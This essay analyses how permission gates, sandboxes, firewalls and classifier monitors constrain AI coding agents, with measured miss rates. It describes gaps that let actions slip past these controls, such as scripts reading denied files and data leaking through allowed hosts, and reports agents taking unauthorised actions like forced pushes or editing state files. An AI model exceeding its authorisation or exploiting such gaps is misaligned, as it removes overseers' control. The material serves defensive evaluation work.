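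The estimate is far too wide, but it is still sound. Write γ(*I*) for the set of numbers that an interval *I* stands for, *f* for an operation such as subtraction and *f*<sup>♯</sup> for the interval version of it. The analyser is sound if every operation satisfies

*f*(γ(*I*), γ(*J*)) ⊆ γ(*f*<sup>♯</sup>(*I*, *J*))

The estimated interval must contain every result the real operation could produce, though it may also contain results that never occur. If each step meets this condition, so does the whole chain of steps. An analyser that finds no zero in the final interval has then proved that no division by zero can happen there.

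The same thing can happen with an agent's script. Suppose a script deletes files from a folder called `build`, taking their names from a list it made earlier. If the analyser can't trace where the names came from, it must assume that a name could begin with `../`, which leads out of the folder. A sound gate would then block the script even if every name on the list was harmless.

### A sound analyser for aircraft software

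Industry uses sound analysers despite their false alarms. Astrée, which researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began to develop in 2001, looks for run-time errors in C programs, such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow and reading beyond the end of an array. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, in November 2003 Astrée proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 had no such errors. The analysis of the 132,000-line program took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC and raised no false alarms. *Fast and sound static analysis*, the product page of AbsInt, which now sells Astrée, lists Airbus France as a user since 2003 and describes a pilot project at Bosch's steering division in 2018.

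Zero false alarms is an unusual result. The École Normale Supérieure page puts the typical rate for general-purpose analysers at 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a 1% rate would leave an engineer 1,000 operations to examine in a program with 100,000. Astrée did better because its designers built it for control software that uses no recursion and does not request extra memory as it runs, and they included special methods for the digital filters common in such software. Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, still reported some false alarms on a first analysis, and said the number had to come down to zero for safety and industrial reasons.

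The proof also rests on assumptions. Feret (2013), one of Astrée's developers, lists the standards for C and for floating-point arithmetic (how computers usually handle fractions), the size of whole numbers on the machine, and the program's input range and maximum running time. If a sensor sends a reading outside the stated range, the proof no longer covers what the program does next.

### A sound check used as a live gate

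Airbus engineers can spend weeks on an alarm before an aircraft flies, but a gate on an agent has to allow or block an action immediately. The eBPF verifier in Linux also has to work quickly. eBPF lets users add small programs to the kernel, the core of the operating system, for jobs such as handling network traffic. A bad program could crash the whole machine, so the kernel checks each program when someone tries to load it and rejects any that fail.

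According to *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026), the verifier checks that a program uses memory safely, has bounded control flow, and finishes on every input. It doesn't have to solve the halting problem to check the last requirement, because it rejects any program it cannot show to be safe, including some that would have finished without trouble.

The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes a more elaborate interval analysis. The verifier follows the possible paths through a program and tracks the smallest and largest value that each register (a slot in the processor that holds one number) could hold. It also tracks which binary digits of the value are certain. When a path passes a test such as "is this number greater than 8?", the verifier narrows the range to match.

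Cai and colleagues give an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes two records, one after the other, into 800 bytes of space. If the first record takes up *u* bytes, the second starts at byte *u* and can be at most 800 − *u* bytes long, so it never goes past byte 800. But the verifier stores the starting point and the length as separate ranges, each [0, 800]. It adds them to get [0, 1600], concludes that the program might write past the end and rejects it. This is the *x* − *x* problem in working software. An analyser that tracked how the two numbers are related could avoid the mistake, but Cai and colleagues say this would make the kernel's code more complex and slower.

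Rejecting safe programs can also cause harm. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) cites an incident in which false rejections of valid networking programs after a reboot cut off a whole cluster of machines. A safety case for an agent that keeps a service running should therefore treat a blocked action as a possible cause of harm. Vishwanathan and colleagues removed one source of false rejections by making the verifier recognise paths that no real run could take. Their check added about 1.5% overhead on average and left the verifier no less strict about the remaining paths.

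Another approach is to let whoever submits the program attach a proof of the step that the verifier could not settle, as two recent projects do. The kernel doesn't need to trust the submitter, because it checks the proof, which is much easier than finding one. For the program with two records, the proof has 33 steps. Cai and colleagues report that the two projects have shown this method can get thousands of safe but previously rejected programs accepted. Xie and colleagues had predicted that most practical sound tools would need some notes from the programmer, because a little extra information can turn an undecidable problem into one that a computer solves quickly. An agent could in principle attach a proof to each script it writes, and the gate would not have to trust the agent either.

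The guarantee depends on the verifier's own code being correct. Vishwanathan and colleagues note that researchers have proved its rules for arithmetic and conditional jumps sound in versions up to Linux 7.1-rc1. But *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) found no comprehensive formal study of the verifier and noted that its code changes a lot with every release. Proof checkers can have bugs too; Cai and colleagues found some in an existing one, so they wrote a replacement with a machine-checked proof that it is correct. Even that proof assumes that the verifier states each problem correctly and that the C compiler works. It is therefore safer for a safety case to say that the verifier "is designed to miss no memory errors" than that it "misses no memory errors", unless the case also gives evidence about the code that actually runs.

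### Soundiness and the case for unsound tools

Most analysis tools are not even designed to be sound. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto, said that every realistic whole-program analysis tool its authors knew of made unsound choices on purpose. The usual reason is that some programming language features are very hard to predict. JavaScript's `eval`, for example, runs a piece of text as a program. A sound analyser would have to assume that unknown text could do anything, and would then raise so many alarms that nobody would use it. A practical analyser may instead assume that `eval` does nothing, unless the analyser can work out the text in advance.

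The manifesto calls such tools "soundy", meaning that they cover most of the language soundly but leave out a few features that experts know about. This doesn't conflict with Astrée's record, because Astrée avoids the hard features by restricting which programs it accepts. The manifesto mainly asks researchers to state what their tools leave out and how much that matters. It notes that very few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval`, so a tool that is "sound except for `eval`" may leave out something that nearly every large program does. This exception would matter even more for a coding agent, which routinely writes text and runs it as a program.

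Xie and colleagues defended unsound tools by weighing the errors a tool misses against the computing time it needs and the time its users spend on it, including on false alarms. A sound tool misses no errors, but it can take so much computing time and user time that people give up on it. They pointed out that C and C++ became the most widely used languages of the 1980s even though their type systems, the rules meant to stop a program from confusing one kind of data with another, were deliberately unsound. Java, the first widely used language with a type system meant to be sound, came only in the mid-1990s. They expected sound tools to catch on where soundness takes little extra time, or where a single missed bug could be catastrophic.

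The same reasoning applies to agents. If an agent works on a copy of a project that its operator can restore in a minute, a fast checker that catches most bad scripts may be more useful than a sound one that blocks half of the good ones. If the agent can send payments, one missed action may do more harm than months of false alarms. An unsound checker can support the claim that harmful actions are rarer than they would be without it, but not the claim that there are none. Somebody has to test the checker to find out how much rarer they are.

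A sound tool can also become unsound in use. Xie and colleagues mention that people sometimes switch off part of a sound analysis to avoid false alarms. A safety case that cites a sound analyser should therefore record the settings used, because the proof of soundness may not cover them.

### The written property and the harm

Cousot describes verification as proving that what a program does satisfies its specification, a description of what it is supposed to do. Somebody has to write the specification, and the proof covers only what they wrote. Astrée proved that the A340's flight control software would not divide by zero or overflow, but Airbus needed other evidence that the software would fly the aircraft well.

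Widely used eBPF verifiers have the same limit. *Yaksha-Prashna* (2026) observes that they check whether a program finishes, uses memory safely and stays within its resource limits, but not what it does to network traffic. A program that discards every message a hospital sends could pass all these checks.

Suppose a gate on an agent's actions soundly enforces the rule "no script may change files outside the project folder". The agent then runs a script that deletes the only copy of a year's measurements, which a colleague had saved inside the folder. The gate has not missed a violation, because the rule covers only files outside the folder.

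## Choosing where a list is enforced and stating what it covers

An operator can enforce a rule such as "no script may change files outside the project folder" in several places. A gate can check the text of each command, check the agent's calls to its tools, or run inside the operating system. For rules about sending data, a gate can also check outgoing traffic at the network edge. The same list supports a different claim in each place because each gate has a different scope, meaning the processes, channels and forms of action it monitors.

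| Where the gate sits | What it sees | What it cannot see | A sentence it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command text | The line that the agent wants to run | What the programs do once they start | "The gate refuses commands written in these forms" |
| Tool call | The tool's name and the values the agent passes to it | What the tool does with those values | "Every payment call names a supplier on file" |
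| Operating system | Requests for files and connections from every process in a restricted environment | The purpose of a request, and processes outside that environment | "No process in this environment can write outside the project folder" |
| Network edge | The destination of each connection that passes through it | Damage to local files, and traffic that takes another route | "These processes can connect only to these hosts" |

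Suppose an agent asks to run `python tidy.py`, and the script deletes a file in a colleague's folder. A gate on the command text can check only those two words, which look harmless. A gate on tool calls can also check that the agent passed them to its shell tool, but this doesn't reveal the deletion. A gate in the operating system receives the request to delete the file and can refuse it without analysing the script. A gate at the network edge can't catch the deletion, because the script sends nothing over the network.

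NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by the chipmaker's AI security testers, recommends operating-system controls because a check on tool calls does not cover what another program does once a tool has started it. An operating-system control covers every process in the sandbox (the restricted environment in the table), however the process started.

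Tool-call gates work better when the tools are narrow. A call to `send_money` includes a recipient and an amount, so a rule can restrict both, but a call to a shell is only a line of text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several things that such a gate might limit, including which tools the agent has, the arguments it passes, how much data comes back and how much authority it can give to a helper agent. A safety case with the claim "the agent has only the access it needs" should specify which of these the gate checks.

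### Claude Code's permission rules

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, write allow, ask and deny rules, which the program applies and the model cannot change. According to Anthropic's documentation as of late October 2026, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. A more specific rule gets no priority. If a company denies every command that begins with `aws`, the program that controls Amazon's cloud services, an allow rule for the narrower `aws s3 ls` has no effect.

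An allow rule near the top therefore cannot override a later denial, as it can in the NIST sample firewall table. Users can still write a deny rule that is too broad, but they will notice it when it blocks their work.

If no rule matches a shell command, the result depends on the mode. Manual mode prompts the user for approval, except for a built-in set of read-only commands. `bypassPermissions` mode skips permission prompts. A safety case that cites the rules must therefore also name the mode.

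Claude Code also treats doubtful matches differently for allow and deny rules:

| Doubtful case | An allow rule applies if | A deny rule applies if |
|---|---|---|
| Several commands joined in one line | It or another ground for permission covers every part | Any part matches |
| An unfamiliar variable set before the command | Never | The command after it matches |
| A link that leads to another file | Both the named path and the real path match | Either path matches |
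| A single folder name, such as `src/**` | The folder is directly inside the current one | The folder is at any depth below the current one |

The row about links is the easiest to work through. A link is a file name that leads to a file somewhere else. Write *n* for the path the agent names, *r* for the real path, *P* for the paths that allow rules cover and *D* for the paths that deny rules cover. Leaving ask rules aside, the allow rules let the agent read the file only if

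*n* ∈ *P*, *r* ∈ *P*, *n* ∉ *D* and *r* ∉ *D*

Suppose a user allows reads in the folder `project` and denies reads in `~/.ssh`, which holds login keys. If `project/key` is a link to one of those keys, its name matches the allow rule, so a gate that checked only names would permit the read. Claude Code blocks it because the key's real path matches the deny rule. If the user had forgotten the deny rule, the allow rule still wouldn't apply, because the real path is outside `project`. Checking real paths as well as names occasionally causes a refusal or prompt over a link to something harmless.

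A file can also change between the check and the read. When Claude Code's file tools open an approved file, they therefore confirm that the path still leads where it did during the check. If they cannot determine where a path leads, they block the request.

Claude Code asks the user about commands that are too complicated for it to parse, instead of treating them as read-only. It also asks about every command longer than 10,000 characters. Asking is safer than permitting the command, but a command too complicated to parse will often be hard for a person to read too.

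All these choices err towards blocking because, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued, people notice a wrong refusal sooner than a wrong permission. Even so, a deny rule for `git push` stops only commands that begin with those words, and it doesn't match a push written another way. Anthropic states that such a rule covers the form the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". The rule is useful against a careless agent, and it supports the claim "Claude Code refuses pushes written in the usual form". To claim "the agent cannot push", the operator would need another control, such as withholding the key that the server requires.

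*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) examined 1,709 published deny-lists and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of them failed to fully block what they were meant to block.

Reviewers should also test that each rule has an effect. Claude Code accepts path rules for its Write tool but never applies them, because it checks file changes only against rules for Edit. Deny rules can also have exceptions. On a machine with neither centrally managed settings nor a company login, an extension the user has installed can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

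Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works similarly. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex applies the strictest matching rule and splits a line into separate commands only if the line is simple. It treats anything with variables, wildcards or loops as one unit, so an allow rule for `git add` cannot approve a longer script that contains it. This helps with allow rules but not with deny rules, because a deny rule can block a forbidden command only if it matches it. Codex also lets rule authors attach examples of commands that a rule should and shouldn't match, and checks them when it loads the rules.

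An allow entry in Codex lets a command run without a prompt and outside the sandbox, so whoever approves the entry also gives up the operating system's protection for that command.

### What an operating-system sandbox adds

Claude Code has an optional sandbox for shell commands and every process they start. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes its original settings, under which commands could read files and write inside the working folder but could not make network connections. Permission prompts fell by 84%. The user doesn't have to judge each unfamiliar command once the operating system limits what it can damage.

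By default, sandboxed commands run without a prompt even if the user has written an "ask" rule for every shell command, because the sandbox replaces that prompt. An ask rule for particular commands, such as those that begin with `git push`, still works. A safety case written before the operator turned on the sandbox may describe approvals that no longer happen.

Supporting the claim "the agent cannot read the password file" requires both a deny rule and the sandbox. A deny rule on the file covers Claude Code's built-in file tools and the shell commands it recognises, such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opens the file directly. The sandbox can stop the script, but it does not govern the built-in Read tool, according to University of Vermont guidance updated in August 2026. Anthropic makes it easier to use both layers by copying the paths in permission rules into the sandbox's configuration.

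The Vermont guidance also notes that users can't override an administrator's deny rule, but they can widen what sandboxed commands may read, because an entry that allows reading takes precedence over one that denies it. So the administrator can promise more about what the Read tool can read than about what a script can.

*Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) documents an operating-system gate in Linux that lets a program restrict itself and every process it starts afterwards. The program first lists the kinds of action that Landlock should handle, such as writing files or making connections. It then adds rules that permit particular cases, such as writing inside one folder. Landlock denies every other action of those kinds. Once the restrictions are in place, the program can add more but cannot remove any.

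Landlock restricts only the kinds of action that a program puts on its first list. It works as an allow-list within each of those kinds, but any kind left off the list stays permitted, as it would under a deny-list. A program that lists file writes but not network connections can still connect anywhere its other permissions allow.

Coverage also depends on the version of Landlock in the machine's kernel. Versions before the third could not stop a program from truncating a file (deleting some or all of its contents). Landlock gained restrictions on TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, in version 4, and on UDP, another common protocol, only in version 10. Salaün recommends that programs use whatever protections the running kernel supports and drop the rest, so that they work everywhere. This is sensible for ordinary software, but the same agent with the same settings can then run with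 weaker limits on an older machine without reporting an error. A safety case therefore has to state the version, as in "on kernels with Landlock version 4 or later, the agent's processes can open TCP connections only on these ports".

Landlock's network rules specify ports, not hosts, so a rule that permits port 443 permits a connection to any secure website that uses it. The Linux seccomp filter can check the number of each system call and its direct arguments, but it can't follow a pointer to the memory where, for instance, a file's name is stored. It can therefore block every request to open a file, but it can't choose between files by name. Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox". A safety case should state which operating-system mechanism enforces the list and what that mechanism can check, because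 a reviewer can't learn either from "the operating system enforces the list".

NVIDIA observes that many agents sandbox only shell commands, while add-on scripts and local tool servers run outside the sandbox. Many sandboxes also share the machine's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let code escape. A virtual machine avoids this sharing by running its own kernel, but it is somewhat slower and can prevent other controls from monitoring what happens inside. When Anthropic put its desktop agent Cowork in a virtual machine, customers found that their security software could no longer monitor activity there.

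### GitHub's firewall for its coding agent

GitHub publishes an unusually frank account of what the firewall at its Copilot cloud agent's network edge does not cover. The agent works on software projects hosted by GitHub and runs in GitHub Actions, the company's service for automated jobs. The firewall limits which internet addresses the agent can reach. It always permits some of GitHub's own hosts and, by default, a recommended list that includes software package registries and certificate authorities. Organisations can add entries, and so can the administrators of individual projects unless the organisation forbids it.

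When the firewall blocks a request, it posts a warning on the proposed change to the project, listing the address and the command that made the request. Reviewers therefore see blocked requests without searching a log.

GitHub lists three limitations of the firewall. It applies only to processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, which runs shell commands, so it doesn't cover processes in the setup steps or Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which give the agent extra tools. It works only inside the GitHub Actions environment. Sophisticated attacks may also bypass it, and GitHub tells users not to treat it as a comprehensive security solution.

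A safety case could turn those limitations into a scope statement like this one:

> While the firewall is on and the agent is running in GitHub Actions, the firewall blocks processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool from connecting to any host that is not on the attached list. The list includes GitHub's hosts, the recommended entries and every entry the organisation or project has added. This claim does not cover MCP servers, setup steps, processes outside GitHub Actions, deliberate attempts to defeat the firewall, or what a permitted host does with the data it receives.

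The statement is longer than "Copilot's internet access is limited by a firewall", but a reviewer can act on every part of it. If the project uses two MCP servers, the safety case needs a separate argument about what each can reach. If it uses none, the operator can say so, and the exclusion adds no risk. The attached list should show the entries in force, because the recommended list omits any that administrators have added.

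The last exclusion in the statement comes from Anthropic's experience with Cowork rather than from GitHub's limitations. Cowork's network gate let the agent reach Anthropic's own servers because the product depends on them. An outsider showed that data could leave by that route and end up in someone else's account, even though the gate had applied its list correctly. Anthropic now describes an entry on a network allow-list as a "capability grant", because it permits every function that the host offers. Anthropic fixed the problem by having a proxy pass requests to those servers only if they carry the session's own credentials.

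Narrower entries also help. In GitHub's firewall, an entry for a domain covers all its subdomains, while an entry for a full web address covers only that protocol and host, and pages under that path. An operator who needs one folder of packages from a company server can permit just that folder.

### How allow-lists widen

A reviewer who approves a list of 25 commands approves only the list as it stands that day, and users can add to it later. In Claude Code, a prompt for `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests, can offer the option "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test \*". If the user picks it to get on with the work, Claude Code saves an allow rule that nobody has vetted separately and that applies to future sessions in the same project. The asterisk makes the rule cover any text that follows `npm test`.

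Claude Code partly guards against this by offering the option only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would permit. When a user approves several commands at once, it also saves a separate rule for each. But users can also write rules by hand, and many of those are very broad.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as `python`, which have much the same effect. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

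The wording does not make clear whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all users, 48% had a rule that permitted almost anything, which would be nearly everyone who had written a rule. If they are shares of the rule-writers, about 24% of all users had such a rule. Either way, a large minority had an allow-list that restricted almost nothing. Anthropic published these numbers while promoting auto mode, in which a classifier judges the agent's actions, so it had a reason to emphasize the weaknesses of hand-written lists. Auto mode sets such broad rules aside because they would let commands skip the classifier.

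People widen their lists because the prompts are tiresome. According to the same article, users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and 62% of users had either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. For someone who will approve anyway, a broad rule only saves time. NVIDIA advises that an agent should never store an approval for an action that breaks its isolation, and should ask again each time. That keeps the list narrow but produces more of the prompts that lead people to widen it.

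An operator can instead prevent users from changing the list. Claude Code has a setting that makes only the administrator's rules apply, and GitHub lets an organisation stop projects from adding entries to the firewall's list. Without such a lock, a safety case should rest on rules collected regularly from users' machines, because a claim such as "only these 25 commands can run without approval" may stop being true within a week of the review.

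### A new list for every task

Lists also widen because one list has to serve every task. A personal assistant that sometimes pays refunds needs permission to send money, and under a fixed list it keeps that permission while it summarises an inbox. Some researchers propose having software write a new, narrow list for each task. Companies have long granted people access by job role because nobody could reissue permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is feasible for agents because their tasks arrive as text that a program can read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise advises developers to tie an agent's permissions to its current task.

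Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a detailed version of this idea from Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Before the agent starts work, a separate language model reads the user's request and the documentation of the available tools. It drafts a policy for that task alone, then checks the draft against a list of common errors. This model normally sees no emails, web pages or other outside material, so an attacker who plants instructions there cannot influence the policy. An ordinary program then checks each tool call against the policy and, if it blocks one, tells the agent why.

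A Sapien policy controls which tools the agent may use and the order in which it calls them. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", a plain allow-list would have to permit two tools, one that lists transactions and one that sends money. The agent could then send any amount to anyone. A Sapien policy can require the agent to list the transactions first, and then permit a payment only if the recipient and amount match a sender and an amount in last week's transactions. This is a security automaton of the kind Schneider described that also stores the results of earlier calls.

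Two further features handle requests that a fixed policy can't cover in advance. If the user asks the agent to do the tasks on an online to-do list, the first policy permits only fetching that page, and Sapien writes the rest once the contents are known. If a rule depends on meaning, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, the policy can include a yes-or-no question for a language model to answer. A wrong "yes" removes only that restriction, and the rules about tools, order and recipients still apply.

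To test security, the researchers assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent and asked whether the policy permitted any series of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They combined automatic checks, a search by another AI model and their own judgement of the remaining cases. For comparison, they had a language model write a plain list of permitted tools for each task.

| Test | Attacks | Plain tool list blocked | Sapien blocked |
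|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (short tasks), four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks), one model | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20-task sample, four models | 40 per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The plain list did much worse on Toolathlon because the researchers wrote its attack goals to use the tools and data each task needed. A list of tool names can't stop an attack that needs only permitted tools. Sapien's rules about arguments and order stopped about twice as many of these attacks, but Sapien still let through more than a third of the full set.

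Agents using Sapien completed almost as many tasks as agents with no policy. On AgentDojo, they completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks, and in the Toolathlon sample they completed 43 of 80 runs, against 45 with no policy. The plain list did worse than Sapien on the long tasks overall, partly because its author could only permit or block a whole tool, and often blocked one that the task turned out to need. Sapien had a larger effect on running time. An average task on the full Toolathlon set took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy, and on short tasks, writing the policy took up most of the running time.

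Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request such as "handle my inbox" produces a broad policy, and that the model writing the policy can misread the request. The guarantee holds only for the policy as written. They also report that, of the attacks that got through, 82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on meaning, such as what the agent wrote in a message to a permitted recipient.

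Broad tools are a more serious limit for coding agents. Sapien can restrict the recipient of a payment, but Rice's theorem limits what any analysis can determine about the behavior of a whole Python program. In the Toolathlon tests, the researchers switched off the tool that runs arbitrary Python for every agent and had Sapien's policies restrict which shell commands could run. The results therefore provide little evidence about users who permit `python` with any arguments, whose lists are the widest.

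Per-task lists also change what evidence a safety case can use. A reviewer can read a fixed list of 25 entries, but nobody reads a policy that a model writes seconds before the agent starts and discards when the task ends. The evidence therefore has to be about the model that writes the policies and how often it makes them too broad. *Trident* (2026) keeps a root policy that people can review, which an administrator writes before deployment. A language model then writes a narrower policy for each task. The agent can exceed the narrower policy only with approval, and nothing can exceed the root policy, even with the user's consent. The safety case can then include a firm claim about the root policy, which somebody has read, and a separate claim, backed by test results, about how much the generated policies narrow it.

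## Estimating how much gets through

Test results are the only evidence available for a gate in which a language model or a person judges each action as it comes up. There is no list to inspect, so the gate's operator can't promise that it always blocks forced pushes, as a deny-list's operator might, or that only 25 approved commands will ever run, as an allow-list's operator might. OpenAI's Codex has such a gate, in which a second model reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) wrote that they do not expect this class of system to provide deterministic guarantees.

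The operator can instead test the gate and report two rates. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the gate permitted, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocked. Both rates depend heavily on which actions the testers chose.

### Claude Code's auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model acts as a classifier and replaces most permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, new terminal sessions now start in this mode by default.

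The classifier doesn't check tools that only read, or edits to files inside the project. It checks nearly everything else in two stages. The first stage quickly decides yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the output of tools, which might contain instructions that an attacker planted.

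Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported these results in March 2026:

| Test | Actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 8.5% falsely blocked | 0.4% falsely blocked |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Synthetic leaks of data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. The second stage cut false blocks to about a twentieth of their previous level, but it also let harmful actions through more often in both other tests. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a project) has not agreed to a forced push.

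### How much 52 actions can show

A test on 52 actions leaves a lot of room for chance. Anthropic gives rates and not counts, but 17% of 52 is closest to 9 misses. A common way to put a 95% interval on a rate is Wilson's formula, where *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of actions and *z* is 1.96:

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 9 misses in 52, the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. If many testers each drew a fresh sample of 52 from the same source and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. A safety case that cites "17%" without the interval therefore overstates the test's precision.

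The count of 9 is a guess, because the published rates may be averages over several runs. The first stage's 6.6% does not match any whole number of misses out of 52, since 3 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%. Repeating the test on the same 52 actions would average out the classifier's inconsistency, but it would not add actions to the sample.

For the synthetic leaks, 57 misses in 1,000 give a much narrower interval, from 4.4% to 7.3%. But Anthropic generated those leaks, so the interval applies only to leaks generated the same way. Real leaks may be easier or harder to spot.

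No interval accounts for two problems with the 52 real actions. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing. If a classifier also tends to miss those, the true miss rate is higher than 17%. Anthropic also used its set of overeager actions to tune the first stage and to choose what the classifier sees, and a classifier usually does better on examples used to tune it than on new ones.

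### The same kind of gate on harder tests

Two independent tests found far higher miss rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to clean up branches and stored files, cancel jobs and restart services. They worded the requests so that the agent could easily pick the wrong target. The agent made 142 changes that the benchmark's rules did not authorise, and auto mode let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

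Much of this came from the gate's scope. Only 91 of the 142 unauthorised changes reached the classifier, because the agent made the other 51 by editing files inside the project. When a command it expected was unavailable, the agent often edited the file that recorded the system's state instead. The classifier missed 64 (70.3%) of the 91 changes that reached it.

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from 17% to a different workload. Their benchmark deliberately places authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. They describe the 17% as a rate on production traffic, but Anthropic measured it on the 52 selected actions. Neither figure predicts the rate for a company whose requests are clearer than the benchmark's or vaguer than those of Anthropic's staff.

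In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products in November. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions, Codex's missed 78 of 84, and the checker in Qwen Code, another coding agent, missed 28 of 35.

They then looked at what the checkers could have known. In 132 of the 143 cases, the action broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of any tool. A user might ask the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, for instance, while the benchmark permits deleting only that user's own files. A careful person reading the same request could have made the same mistake. When the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope and submitted the same actions again, both kinds of error fell:

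| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Falsely blocked, original request | Falsely blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The researchers took these sentences from the benchmark's answers, so they were always complete and correct, but users will write worse ones. Yang and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a miss rate also report how the testers decided which actions were unauthorised, what information the requests contained about scope, and what information about each target was available to the checker.

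Their results also show that a small test can be unstable. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 unauthorised actions three times, each time with the original requests, and missed 13, then 10, then 16 of them (42% to 67%).

A checker can also get a low miss rate by accident. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checker with a stronger model, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24. But the stronger model had refused to answer any request that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224 authorised actions from another benchmark. A reviewer who saw only the miss rate would have concluded that the stronger model had better judgement.

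### People as gates

The obvious alternative is to ask a person. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in March. Most of these prompts concern harmless commands that users are right to approve, so the approval rate doesn't measure how often they miss a harmful one. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

To measure how often people miss a dangerous command, somebody has to show them one. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053. Auto mode alone blocked 800, and the testers alone blocked 6. The remaining cells of the table follow by subtraction:

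| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands, and they missed more as they tired of the prompts. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's miss rate did not change with session length. A safety case that relies on an "ask" rule should therefore state how many prompts each person sees.

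The testers may have taken less care than they would with their own projects, because they worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs. Anthropic was also promoting auto mode when it published the study. Still, the gap between 14% and 89% is too large to dismiss for these reasons. The gap applies to people clicking through routine prompts, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

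Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often such harm occurs in ordinary sessions. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may also have been doing different work.

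### Why two layers miss more than multiplication predicts

An operator might use both gates, so that a command runs only if the classifier and a person each permit it. In Anthropic's study, 110 of the 1,053 commands got past both. Multiplying the two miss rates underestimates this, because 86.4% × 11.0% is 9.5%, or about 100 commands.

The practical effect of the difference of ten is clearest among the 116 commands that the classifier missed, the only ones for which a second layer matters. At their overall rate of 13.6%, the testers would have caught about 16 of these, but they caught 6. If the 1,053 trials were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

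Multiplying the layers' miss rates works only if a miss by one layer doesn't change the probability that the other misses too. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this condition usually doesn't hold for backup programs that separate teams develop for the same task in the hope that they won't fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the input is probably a hard one and the other program is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams never talk to each other.

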